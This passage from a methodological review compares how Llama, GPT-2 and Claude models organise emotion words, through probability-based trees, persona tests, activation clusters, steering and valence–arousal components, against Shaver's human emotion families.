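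| "We danced all night at her wedding." | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "Something moved in the empty house." | 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 |

For joy and optimism, the matrix entry is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.22. The full matrix is:

| | Joy | Optimism | Fear | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 1.0025 | 0.22 | 0.045 | 1.2675 |
| Optimism | 0.22 | 0.0925 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Fear | 0.045 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.855 |

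The probability of joy given optimism is 0.22/0.3125, or about 0.70, and the probability of optimism given joy is 0.22/1.2675, or about 0.17. Both conditions hold, so optimism falls under joy. The probability of joy given fear is only 0.05, so fear stays separate from joy.

The general idea is older than language models. Sanderson and Croft's *Deriving concept hierarchies from text* arranged words and phrases from a set of documents into a hierarchy using subsumption, a kind of co-occurrence. Okawa and colleagues replace the documents with a language model's probabilities.

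### The parent may only be the commoner word

Okawa and colleagues take the second condition to mean that the parent is the more general emotion. The condition may have a simpler reading, based on some algebra that they do not carry out.

The matrix is symmetric: the entry for joy and optimism equals the entry for optimism and joy, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. The two probabilities in the second condition are therefore the same number divided by two different row totals:

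C(a, b) / total(b) < C(a, b) / total(a)

This holds exactly when b's row total, total(b), is larger than a's, total(a). A word's row total is close to the sum of its probabilities over all the sentences. The difference is that each sentence is weighted in proportion to the combined probability the model gives the listed words for that sentence. So between two linked words, the parent is the one the model predicts more often.

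Common words are often, but not always, general ones. People usually call a robin a "bird", which is Rosch's basic level, rather than an "animal". Suppose a model gives "bird" a probability of 0.7 and "animal" 0.1 for every sentence about a robin or a sparrow. The probability of "bird" given "animal" is then 0.875, and the probability of "animal" given "bird" is 0.125, so the rule wrongly classifies animals as a kind of bird.

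The choice of sentences can also reverse a link. If the example above had three more sentences, each with joy at 0.2 and optimism at 0.7, optimism given joy would rise to 0.35 and joy given optimism would drop to 0.29. At a threshold of 0.3, joy would then fall under optimism. This reversal would come from the larger share of hopeful sentences in the sample, with no change in what the words mean.

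The first condition is more informative because it links two words only if one gets a good share of the probability in sentences where the other is likely. A word with over 30% of the probability in every sentence would sit above all the rarer words regardless of meaning, but this is unlikely with 5,000 varied sentences. How the words are grouped is therefore better evidence about a model than which word is on top.

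The levels also differ in meaning from those in Shaver's tree, because every branch point in an emotion tree is one of the words, whereas Shaver's tree has all 135 words at the tips of the branches and groups of words at the branch points. No word on the list means "pleasant emotion", so an emotion tree has no obvious place for the split between positive and negative that came first in all the human card sorts. Okawa and colleagues acknowledge that their hierarchy does not represent valence or arousal.

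### Larger models and deeper trees

Okawa and colleagues built trees for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and for the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. The larger the Llama model, the more complex its tree was.

Okawa and colleagues measured the complexity of the trees in two ways. Total path length is the sum of the depths of all the words in a tree, so it increases when the tree gains words or levels. Average depth is less affected by the number of words. Both measures increased with model size across a range of thresholds. The researchers compare this with how children learn to distinguish broad emotional states and then finer ones, and suggest that larger models may be more emotionally intelligent.

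That suggestion calls for caution because the rule links words only when a model spreads its probability over several of them, but not too many. A useless model that divided its probability evenly over all 135 words would produce no tree, because each word would get less than 1% and none could reach a threshold of 0.3. An ideal model that always put all its probability on the single correct word would also produce no tree, because no two words would ever reach the threshold for the same sentence.

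GPT-2's failure may therefore mean that it has no organised emotion vocabulary, or that its predictions after this phrase are too diffuse for the rule to detect one. Similarly, the Llama trees may grow deeper because larger models make finer distinctions, or only because their predictions are less diffuse. Researchers could test this by spreading out the larger model's probabilities until they were as diffuse as the smaller model's, then rebuilding the tree. If the extra levels remained, they would be better evidence of finer distinctions.

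A tree's depth does not show whether its distinctions match human ones. Okawa and colleagues write in their lay summary that the trees of larger models increasingly resemble the organisation proposed in psychology. They judge by eye that the groupings of the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models are closer to Shaver's than those of the 8-billion one. Their correlations only partly support this. The match is best at 70 billion parameters and lower at 405 billion, where the tree is deepest, whether one scores the distances as 0 or 1 or counts steps through the tree.

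The figures also differ between versions of the paper. One gives 0.55, 0.73 and 0.47 for the 0-or-1 comparison, which would make the largest model the worst match of the three. Both sets peak at 70 billion parameters. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest model's lower score could come from how the researchers cut the trees into clusters. A deep tree may break into many small clusters, which would lower the score even if each cluster stayed within one of Shaver's families. Shaver's own subgroups score poorly against his families in much the same way.

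### What the colour gap measures

The human measure in these correlations is the "color gap" between two words on a wheel version of Shaver's tree. Okawa and colleagues do not define the term, which could mean either whether the two words have the same colour or how far apart their colours are around the wheel.

The choice makes a large difference. Shaver's family sizes are enough to calculate the scores that two simple groupings would get with 0-or-1 distances on the machine side. For the second column, the colours run in the order love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness, fear, and the gap between two words is the number of sectors between them, counted the shorter way round.

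| Grouping | Gap is same or different colour | Gap is steps around the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Shaver's six families exactly | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Love and joy against everything else | 0.48 | 0.76 |

If the gap is measured in steps, a grouping that separates only pleasant from unpleasant words scores slightly higher than one that recovers all six families, because most of the long distances on this wheel are between pleasant and unpleasant words. The 70-billion-parameter model's correlation of 0.64 would be close to the maximum possible with 0-or-1 distances, but it would not show that the model distinguishes anger from fear.

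The scores are easier to interpret if the gap is scored only as same or different. The 70-billion-parameter model's 0.64 is then well above the 0.48 that valence alone would produce, the 405-billion model's 0.51 is barely above it, and the 8-billion model's 0.38 is below it.

The reported p-values do not help us choose between these interpretations, because they compare the models only with chance. A comparison with the valence-only grouping would be more useful.

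### Right family, wrong word

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the families are present in the predicted words. For each of the 135 emotion words, GPT-4o wrote 20 paragraph-long scenarios that involved the emotion without naming it, 2,700 in total. Llama 405B then predicted the emotion in each scenario. It predicted the exact word for only 15.2%, but a word from the right family for 87.1%.

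Always answering "sadness" would get the family right 27% of the time, since 37 of the 135 words belong to it. A model that could only tell pleasant from unpleasant, and answered "joy" for pleasant words and "sadness" for unpleasant ones, would reach about 52%. To reach 87.1%, Llama must therefore separate at least the larger families within each valence, which the correlations could not show.

Llama's 15.2% accuracy is well above the 0.7% expected from guessing among all 135 words. Even a model that always identified the right family, but picked a word from it at random, would be right only 4.4% of the time, so Llama's predictions carry some information about the finer distinctions. It is hard to know what accuracy to expect, because nobody asked people to do the same task with 135 words. Many readers would struggle to tell a scenario written for "bliss" from one written for "elation".

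Smaller models show the same contrast on text that people wrote. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) tested seven models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters on 36,308 comments from GoEmotions. This dataset contains English Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". When the models had to name the emotion without seeing a list, they gave the annotated label for 8–16% of the comments. With the list, the six larger models reached 21–27%. When they had to choose from only Ekman's six emotions and neutral, those six models reached 36–44%.

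These percentages are not directly comparable with Okawa's because the models are much smaller, the labels are different, and a short Reddit comment often contains fewer clues to the emotion than a paragraph written to convey one. But the gap between 44% and 87.1% is large enough to suggest that Llama 405B would do worse on ordinary text.

Iyer and colleagues also converted the models' answers from the 28-label task into broad families. The resulting scores were about as high as when they asked the models for the families directly. Accuracy rises when the categories are broader even if the answers stay the same, so the jump from 15.2% to 87.1% does not by itself show that Llama organises emotions into families.

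Second, when the models answered without a list of labels, 19–49% of their answers matched none of the labels. Some of these answers were sensible but not on the list. For example, the smallest Llama model answered "Positive Emotional State" for a comment labelled "love", in which someone compliments another user's flair. The exact score therefore partly measures whether a model uses the researchers' vocabulary.

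### Surprise read as fear

Overall accuracy barely reflects performance on surprise, because the three surprise words account for only 2% of the scenarios. Llama 405B did much worse on those scenarios, choosing a surprise word in 41.7% of cases, while people chose "surprise" in 56.4%. Most of Llama's errors were fear words.

With 20 scenarios for each of the three words, 41.7% corresponds to 25 right answers out of 60. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 30% and 54%. The human figure comes from a study in which 60 people judged one scenario for each of 135 emotion words. Only three of those scenarios concerned surprise, so one ambiguous scenario could change the human average for surprise substantially.

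People and Llama also had different tasks. The participants chose from six family names, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Llama's prediction could be any of the 135 words, of which three counted as surprise and 17 as fear. Shaver's students put "shock" and "alarm" in the fear family. If a scenario describes someone who opens a door to a shouting crowd of friends and Llama predicts "shock", this counts as mistaking surprise for fear, though most people would call "shock" a reasonable answer. A breakdown by word would show how many errors are of this kind.

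Another possibility, raised by Okawa and colleagues, is that GPT-4o wrote frightening scenarios when it should have written surprising ones. In that case, some of Llama's "errors" would be correct descriptions of the text. People also disagreed with the intended label more than 40% of the time, which fits this explanation.

Other studies suggest that the confusion is not specific to fear. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025) tested several models on social media posts and found that their most frequent error was confusing surprise with anger (215 cases). The models also mistook surprise for happiness in 117 cases and for sadness in 84. Surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, so a model that relies on valence will tend to assign a surprising event to whichever emotion family fits the rest of the text.

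Some models may also predict fear too often. *Few-shot text-based emotion detection* (2025) describes a system that recognised 88% of texts that expressed fear but also found fear in 30% of those that did not. If Llama also over-predicts fear, surprise would be the worst affected family because it has so few words of its own.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Physics of AI's research note on the project gives Llama 405B's accuracy for surprise as 70%, which is higher than the human figure in the paper. The note's results and the paper's can't both come from the same test, and a difference this large suggests that the result depends heavily on the scenarios or the scoring. It is too early to conclude that language models have a general problem with surprise. The human card sorts don't provide a firm standard for this family either.

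### Trees under different personas

Okawa and colleagues also asked Llama 405B to answer as different kinds of people. They replaced the prompt's usual ending with phrases such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is", and varied gender, ethnicity, religion, age, income, education and disability. They built a tree from each persona's answers to the 2,700 scenarios, using a threshold of 0.3. Most trees had about 100 links.

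| Personas compared | Scenarios with a different prediction, out of 2,700 | Links that differ between the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Male and female | 419 | 12 |
| Aged 30 and aged 70 | 312 | 15 |
| More and less educated | 400 | 27 |
| American and Asian | 531 | 29 |
| High and low income | 707 | 36 |
| Able-bodied and physically disabled | 744 | 43 |
| Aged 10 and aged 70 | 798 | 69 |

Some of the changes follow stereotypes. With an Asian persona, Llama often labelled scenarios of anger, fear and sadness as "shame". With a Hindu persona, it tended towards "guilt". With a physically disabled persona, it labelled 26.5% of all scenarios "frustration". Accuracy was lower for female, Black, low-income and less educated personas than for their comparison groups. Among the combinations of race, gender and income, it was lowest for a low-income Black woman.

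"Accuracy" is an awkward term here. An answer counts as correct if it matches the word GPT-4o received when it wrote the scenario, but the persona is a reader of the scenario, not a character in it, and two readers can disagree about a story without either being wrong. The results do show that a few words about the reader's identity change how Llama describes the same events.

An emotion tree depends on the prompt as well as the model. Changing the persona from a child of ten to a person of seventy altered 69 links. Okawa and colleagues interpret such differences as effects of the persona, and many probably are. Estimating how many would require measuring how much the tree changes with an irrelevant phrase, such as "As a person wearing a blue shirt". The neutral and persona prompts also differ in wording beyond the persona itself. The neutral prompt says "The emotion in this sentence is",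 while the persona prompts say "I think the emotion involved in this situation is". This difference could explain part of the fall in accuracy for surprise, from 41.7% with the neutral prompt to 17.2% for the female persona and 6.7% for the Black persona.

Across 26 personas, accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with the tree's total path length and 0.48 with its average depth. The physically disabled persona had both the simplest tree and the lowest accuracy. Okawa and colleagues conclude that the shape of a tree predicts how well a model recognises emotions. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the tree and the accuracy come from the same predictions. When "frustration" makes up more than a quarter of the answers, accuracy must fall. The word's average share of the probability also comes close to the 0.3 threshold, so many unrelated words can become its direct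 children, while the words it displaces lose the probability they need to be parents. A stronger test would build the trees from one set of scenarios and measure accuracy on another.

### Comparison with 60 people

To see whether people show similar differences, the researchers recruited 60 participants through the online service Prolific. Some of the participants' patterns matched Llama's. Black participants and Llama's Black persona were both more likely than others to read fear as anger, and women and the female persona were more likely to read anger as fear. These tendencies were stronger in people than in Llama. Participants and personas with more education did better than those with less.

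Women recognised the intended emotion more often than men, but Llama was more accurate with a male persona than with a female one. Llama may therefore have learned the mistakes people associate with women but not how well women recognise emotions. The sixty participants were divided by gender, ethnicity and education, so the groups were small. Both the agreements and this disagreement between Llama and the participants are weak evidence until someone repeats the study with a larger sample.

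Participants had to choose from six words, which also limits the comparison. A participant who saw disgust in a scenario had to call it anger or something else on the list. Okawa and colleagues accept that people may recognise more subtle emotions than this format allowed them to report.

### Other checks

GPT-4o wrote all these scenarios. To test Llama on text written by people, Okawa and colleagues compared its predictions with the human labels for Reddit comments in GoEmotions. The female persona again shifted answers towards fear, and the Black persona shifted them towards anger. This supports the persona results, but the test compared only labels, so it does not show whether Reddit comments would produce the same hierarchy as GPT-4o's sentences.

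Okawa and colleagues also reworded the prompt and tested variants of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good answers. Such checks can show whether a finding depends on one wording or one family of models. In their discussion, they state that reinforcement learning helps to close the gap on surprise. If so, confusing surprise with fear may be a weakness of particular models rather than a lasting feature of how language models organise emotion words.

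One way to test the rule itself is to correct the probabilities for how common each word is before building the tree. Links that kept their direction after the correction would be much more likely to reflect a real difference between general and specific emotions.

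## Clusters among emotion vectors inside models

An emotion tree is based only on a model's next-word probabilities after one particular phrase. A model's activations are not limited in this way, and Sofroniew and colleagues used them to group the emotion concepts of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed an emotion vector for each of 171 emotion words, nearly all adjectives such as "happy", "desperate" and "on edge".

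### From stories to vectors

Claude itself wrote the texts. For each emotion, the researchers asked it for 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a tenant who receives an eviction notice. That came to 1,200 stories per emotion, or about 205,000 in all. Each story had to follow a character who feels the emotion and convey it through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended emotion came across.

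They then recorded Claude's activations on the stories and turned them into vectors in four steps:

1. For each story, they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then.
2. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions.
4. They removed directions that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

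They did this at every layer, but most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The stories cover the same topics for every emotion, so fences and evictions occur as often in the happy stories as in the angry ones. These topics therefore affect all the averages about equally, and the subtraction in step 3 removes most of their influence.

An invented example shows why the subtraction is necessary. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the story averages were (13, 11) for "afraid", (14, 10) for "terrified" and (9, 9) for "happy". The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Before the subtraction, "afraid" has a similarity of 0.997 with both "terrified" and "happy". All three averages point in nearly the same direction because they include whatever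 is common to all the stories.

The mean of the three is (12, 10). Subtracting it leaves (1, 1) for "afraid", (2, 0) for "terrified" and (−3, −1) for "happy". "Afraid" now has a similarity of 0.71 with "terrified" and −0.89 with "happy".

The subtraction also makes every vector depend on the word list. A list with more words for fear would move the mean towards fear and shift all the vectors. Because the 171 vectors now add up to zero, each must have a negative similarity with at least some of the others. Sofroniew and colleagues found negative similarities between emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness. This finding is still informative, because the subtraction doesn't guarantee that the negative pairs will be the ones with opposite valence.

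Step 4 is meant to remove features unrelated to emotion. The researchers had Claude write matter-of-fact dialogues about subjects such as programming and geography, and used principal-components analysis to find the directions in which the activations on these dialogues varied most. They took enough of the top directions to account for half of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. Removing a direction *u* of length 1 from a vector *v* means replacing *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u*)*u*, where *v*·*u* is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The step made the results less noisy, but the main findings were the same without it.

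### The ten clusters

The researchers grouped the vectors with k-means. To find ten clusters, k-means starts with ten provisional centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and reassigns the vectors, repeating both steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means always returns the number of clusters requested, even if the vectors don't form that many separate groups. The result can also depend on the starting centres. Because k-means normally uses straight-line distance, the vectors' lengths affect the result as well as their directions, unless the researcher first scales them all to the same length.

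Claude suggested the names of the clusters, which run roughly from pleasant to unpleasant.

| Cluster | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | ecstatic, happy, optimistic, vibrant |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, content, patient, safe |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | grateful, hopeful, loving, relieved |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | greedy, proud, smug, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
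| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, depressed, lazy, tired |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | contemptuous, furious, irritated, stubborn |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | anxious, embarrassed, puzzled, terrified |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | guilty, heartbroken, jealous, sad |

Sofroniew and colleagues write that these groupings align well with intuitive taxonomies of emotion, but they do not score the groupings against any particular taxonomy. They regard the result mainly as a check that the vectors are meaningful, and expect that much simpler representations of the words might show a similar structure.

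### Shaver's families among the clusters

The published lists allow a word-by-word comparison of the clusters with Shaver's families. The counts and scores that follow come from a new calculation based on Sofroniew and colleagues' lists, not from their paper.

Shaver's 135 words are nouns, so the comparison matches "guilty" with "guilt", "furious" with "fury", and so on. Three matches are looser: "afraid" with "fear", "desperate" with "despair" and "pleased" with "pleasure". The list for Claude contains both "hope" and "hopeful", but only "hope" counts as a match. Of the words on Claude's list, 84 have a counterpart in Shaver's study.

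| Claude's cluster | Love | Joy | Surprise | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peaceful Contentment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive Pride | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Playful Amusement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depleted Disengagement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
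| Hostile Anger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Despair and Shame | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 22 | 3 | 21 | 18 | 15 |

**Fear, anger and sadness.** All 15 fear words are in one cluster. Most of the anger words are also grouped together, as are most of the sadness words. In total, 43 of the 54 words in these three families are in the cluster that corresponds to their family. This is the best evidence of agreement in the table, because valence alone could not separate these families.

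Anger loses seven words. "Envious" and "jealous", which form their own subgroup in Shaver's tree, move to the despair cluster, as do "bitter" and "tormented". The placement of "tormented" is hard to call a mistake, since most people probably associate torment with misery at least as much as with anger. "Spiteful" and "vengeful" join "proud", and "disgusted" joins the fear words.

Some other differences come from comparing adjectives with nouns. Shaver's students put "insult" in the sadness family, near "rejection" and "humiliation", but a character who feels insulted is often angry, and "insulted" is in Claude's anger cluster. The students also put "sympathy" in the sadness family, next to "pity", but "sympathetic" describes a kind person, and Claude's vector for it is in a cluster with "kind" and "compassionate".

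The words in the joy family fall into five clusters, all at least partly pleasant. Fifteen are in Exuberant Joy. The rest include quieter states such as "content", "relieved" and "satisfied". "Proud" and "triumphant", another of Shaver's subgroups, stay together but share a cluster with "greedy", "smug" and "vindictive". This is closer to the Basque grouping of pride with anger than to the American grouping of pride with joy, although Claude learned much of its vocabulary from English text.

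**Love.** Only five of Shaver's 16 love words have a counterpart, so there is little evidence on this family. "Loving", "compassionate" and "sentimental" share a cluster with "grateful" and "hope". "Infatuated" is in the despair cluster with "heartbroken", "lonely" and "nostalgic". This grouping is a little like the "sad love" family from Beijing, but one or two words are not enough evidence that Claude has such a family.

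The remaining love word, "aroused", is in the fear cluster because the word has two meanings. Shaver's "arousal" belongs with lust and desire, and Hupka and colleagues list it as one of his subgroups. In Russell's study, "aroused" means activated or stirred up, which is much closer to "alert" and "tense". Claude's stories about "aroused" characters probably used the word in Russell's sense.

**Surprise.** The three surprise words are all in the Fear and Overwhelm cluster rather than in one of their own. That cluster also contains "awestruck", "bewildered", "dumbstruck", "mystified", "perplexed" and "puzzled", so it combines fear words with a large group of words for being unable to make sense of something. The link may be the sense of being overwhelmed, as Claude's name for the cluster suggests. Llama 405B also tended to choose fear words for surprising scenarios, so both models seem to associate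 surprise with fear, but neither study shows how common this is among models.

**Shame and guilt.** "Ashamed", "guilty", "regretful", "remorseful" and "humiliated" are all in the despair cluster, as they would be in the American tree. "Embarrassed" is in the fear cluster with "self-conscious" and "mortified". It is the only one of these words that departs from the American tree, which also puts "mortification" with fear. The boundary may separate anxiety about how one looks to others from feeling bad about oneself. Basque speakers put their general word for shame with fear.

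**Calm and tired states.** Shaver's families barely overlap with two of the clusters. Peaceful Contentment and Depleted Disengagement have 24 members between them, but each contributes only one word to the table. Russell's study is a better comparison because 27 of its 28 words are also on the list for Claude. Five of his calm and pleasant words ("at ease", "calm", "content", "relaxed" and "serene") share one cluster. His four words for tiredness or boredom ("bored", "droopy", "sleepy" and "tired") share another with "depressed", whereas "sad", "gloomy" and "miserable" are in the despair cluster. Claude's clusters therefore include some distinctions in arousal that a comparison with Shaver's word list could not have shown.

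### A score for the agreement

The 84 words form 3,486 pairs. Shaver's families join 712 of them and Claude's clusters join 618, with an overlap of 409. Chance would produce an overlap of about 126. The adjusted Rand index is therefore:

(409 − 126) / (665 − 126) = 0.52

where 665 is the average of 712 and 618. The table compares this score with those of some other groupings of the same 84 words, again by a new calculation.

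| Grouping of the 84 words | Adjusted Rand index against Shaver's six families |
|---|---|
| Love and joy against everything else | 0.34 |
| Shaver's own subgroups | 0.42 |
| Claude's ten clusters | 0.52 |
| Claude's clusters merged by hand into four | 0.59 |
| The four clusters of the Dutch and Indonesian study | 0.85 |

Claude's clusters match the American families clearly better than a division by valence alone does, but considerably less closely than the Dutch and Indonesian taxonomy does. Leaving out the three loose matches changes the score only slightly, to 0.51. Part of the gap comes from words that speakers of different languages also group differently. Without the surprise words and "ashamed", "disgusted" and "proud", the score rises to 0.59.

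The choice of ten clusters also affects the score, because ten clusters cannot exactly reproduce six families. With clusters of these sizes, the highest possible score is 0.91. The hand-merged version in the table combines the first five clusters into one pleasant group and adds Depleted Disengagement to Despair and Shame. This raises the score to 0.59, mostly because it reunites the joy family.

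Running k-means with fewer clusters would not necessarily give the same four groups, because k-means redraws all the boundaries instead of merging existing clusters. Using more clusters might separate surprise from fear. If only the three surprise words moved to their own cluster, the score would be 0.56, because so few pairs are involved.

Sofroniew and colleagues settled on ten clusters after trying several numbers. This is fine in an exploratory analysis, but it makes the agreement less impressive than if they had fixed the number beforehand. A fairer summary would give the score for every number of clusters from, say, 4 to 25. Words that stayed together across that range would be much better evidence of a family than words that share a cluster at ten.

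### What depends on the stories

The clusters describe how Claude represents these particular stories, which it wrote under instructions that encouraged physical description. The published samples suggest that this could affect some of the odd placements.

In one story for "proud", the narrator imagines a doubting brother's face when he hears what some paintings are worth. In another, the narrator answers a letter from an unknown half-sister by telling her how long a restaurant's waiting list is. Others are warmer, such as one about a man admiring his niece's exhibition. But if many of the 1,200 stories show people boasting, it is not surprising that "proud" is grouped with "smug". Stories about parents at graduations might have put it with joy.

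The samples for "surprised" and "afraid" share many bodily signs, such as racing hearts and characters dropping what they are holding. Many of the 100 topics also involve an unwelcome discovery, such as a partner's secret phone calls or an online diary that its writer never meant to publish. Subtracting the mean removes a topic's average effect, but surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the event, so unpleasant topics may produce mostly unpleasant surprise. The vectors for surprise and fear might therefore be close even if Claude can distinguish the two concepts well. Adding topics such as birthday parties and lottery wins and repeating the procedure would be an easy test.

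Two checks by Sofroniew and colleagues are evidence against the worst versions of this worry. They compared the similarities among the vectors at 14 layers and found a fairly stable pattern from the early-middle layers to the late ones, so the clusters probably do not depend on which layer was chosen. They also got similar results from dialogues instead of stories. But Claude wrote the dialogues too, so this check doesn't show whether texts written by people would produce the same clusters.

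Another of their experiments shows how much emotion vectors can depend on the texts used to compute them. They generated dialogues in which a speaker has reason to feel one of 15 emotions but displays a different one, such as a man who calmly discusses a promotion he desperately wanted. They computed a vector for each underlying emotion, and these vectors had very low cosine similarity with the story vectors for the same emotions. The anger vector was relatively close to the story vectors for "docile" and "hurt".

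Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the new vectors as representing the deflection of an emotion, because they are most active when someone denies or avoids showing a feeling. That seems right, and it means the low similarity does not discredit the story vectors. But the low similarity shows that "the anger vector" is shorthand for a direction obtained from one kind of text. A taxonomy built from the same model using dialogues about hidden feelings could look quite different from the ten clusters.

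### Steering and the boundaries between clusters

Sofroniew and colleagues also added emotion vectors to Claude's activations, a technique called steering. Adding a vector made Claude more likely to follow "He feels" with the matching emotion word. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity made it prefer that activity more, and adding the "hostile" vector made it prefer the activity less. This is good evidence that Claude uses the vectors, and that they are not just detectable patterns in its activations.

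Steering experiments are not evidence for the clusters, because each experiment adds one vector at a time and would give the same result however one grouped the words. The side effects of steering do not follow the cluster boundaries closely either. When the prompt was "I feel", the "desperate" vector also raised the probabilities of "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous", which belong to three different clusters. Researchers could test the boundaries by taking pairs of emotion vectors with equal cosine similarity, some within a cluster and some across a boundary, and checking whether the pairs within a cluster change Claude's behaviour more similarly. If they did not, the clusters would only be a convenient summary of the distances between vectors.

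### The clustering inside Llama

Okawa and colleagues clustered the internal representations of GPT-2 and the three Llama models, using the same words and sentences as for the emotion trees. The hierarchies became deeper as the models grew, but the groupings diverged from the psychological ones. The researchers counted this divergence in favour of their emotion trees.

The increase in depth is weak evidence that the model makes finer distinctions, because a deeper tree may just be more lopsided. Standard hierarchical clustering of 135 words always makes 134 merges, even if the data are random. If each merge joins two groups of about the same size, no word is more than eight levels down, but if each merge adds a single word to one growing group, the tree can be 134 levels deep.

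The divergence from psychology is harder to interpret. The clustering method may have missed structure that exists in the model. Activations for different emotions can all point in nearly the same direction until researchers subtract what the activations share, as in the example with "afraid" and "happy". Okawa and colleagues do not describe this step, and they do not state which layer they used or how they measured distance. Any of these choices could have hidden the structure. Claude's clusters partly support this explanation, because they show that the families can be visible inside a language model when researchers prepare the activations carefully.

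The other possibility is that they favoured the method that agreed with the theory. They treated the emotion trees' resemblance to Shaver's families as a sign that the trees were more accurate, but the study was meant to find out whether the models organise emotions as people do. A method chosen because it agrees with people is bound to show agreement, so the result is weaker evidence about the models than it seems.

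Suppose a doctor checks a patient for fever with two thermometers, and one reads 37 degrees and the other 39. The doctor can learn which to trust by testing both in water of a known temperature. Choosing the first because it gives a normal temperature would assume that the patient is well, which is what the doctor is trying to find out.

The clustering may well have been crude, and the researchers may also have had no independent grounds for setting it aside. The wine-aroma test does not provide such grounds, because there too they judged the tree by its agreement with a human wheel. A crude method seems the more likely cause of the divergence, given how sensitive activations are to preparation. But the two studies used different models (Claude and Llama), words, texts and clustering procedures, so the success with one model cannot show what went wrong with the other.

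The missing test is fairly simple, because Meta has released the Llama models for anyone to download and inspect. Researchers could write stories for Shaver's 135 words, follow Anthropic's four steps with Llama, and use the same index to score the resulting clusters and the emotion tree against the six families. They would need to choose the layer and the number of clusters in advance.

Researchers could also compare the two methods without relying on psychology, for example by testing how well each taxonomy predicts which emotions the model will confuse on new texts. If the internal clusters predicted Llama's errors better than the emotion tree did, they would be the better description of Llama, however little they resembled Shaver's families. The new texts would have to differ from those used to build either taxonomy, and preferably be written by people, since the emotion tree comes from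 Llama's predictions and would otherwise have an advantage.

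## Valence and arousal in model activity

The ten clusters are one way to summarise the 171 emotion vectors in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for dimensions along which the whole set varies, to see whether these dimensions resemble valence and arousal, the two axes of Russell's circumplex. Several other groups have asked the same question about different models. The question is convenient to study because psychologists have published valence and arousal ratings for thousands of words.

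### Finding the main directions

An emotion vector contains thousands of numbers, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which the vectors spread out most, called the first component. The second component is the line at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Statisticians measure spread as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and report each component's share of the total.

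The three invented vectors from the previous section can serve again: (1, 1) for "afraid", (2, 0) for "terrified" and (−3, −1) for "happy". The squares of these six numbers add up to 16. The best line runs in the direction (0.96, 0.29), and the three words have positions of 1.25, 1.91 and −3.16 along it. The squares of the positions add up to 15.2, so the first component holds 95% of the variance. "Happy" is at one end and "terrified" at the other, so the component would correlate strongly with people's ratings of pleasantness. (Which end gets the minus sign is arbitrary.)

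PCA receives only the vectors, with no information about valence, so a match between the first component and human valence ratings is informative. But PCA ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, regardless of what the directions mean. An irrelevant difference between the texts, such as their length, can come first if it is large enough. A distinction that the model represents clearly but with little variance may come tenth, or be split between several components.

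### The first two components in Claude

In Claude, the first component explains 26% of the variance and the second 15%, far more than the roughly 0.6% that each of the 170 possible components would explain if the variance were spread evenly.

For human ratings, Sofroniew and colleagues used the PAD norms, which rate words for pleasure, arousal and dominance. Russell and Albert Mehrabian developed this scheme in the 1970s. Only 45 of the 171 words have a rating. Across those 45, the first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and the second correlates with arousal at 0.66. Given sampling error alone, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and from about 0.45 to 0.80 for arousal.

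Squaring the correlations shows that the two measures share 66% of their variation for valence and 44% for arousal, so the second component is only loosely an arousal scale. Sofroniew and colleagues found that arousal occupies a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

The words at the ends of the components also suggest an imperfect match. The first component runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, but in Russell's circle fear is highly activated as well as unpleasant, and the most purely unpleasant words are ones like "miserable". The second component separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. Claude's components may therefore be tilted relative to the human axes, with some arousal mixed into the first.

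Claude does much better when asked to rate the words directly. Its ratings agree closely with the human norms on both scales, so it has no particular difficulty with arousal, unless it is only repeating published ratings. Its valence and arousal ratings are almost uncorrelated across all 171 words (−0.02), so the word list does not make the two scales overlap. The weaker result for arousal probably comes from how PCA divides up the variance.

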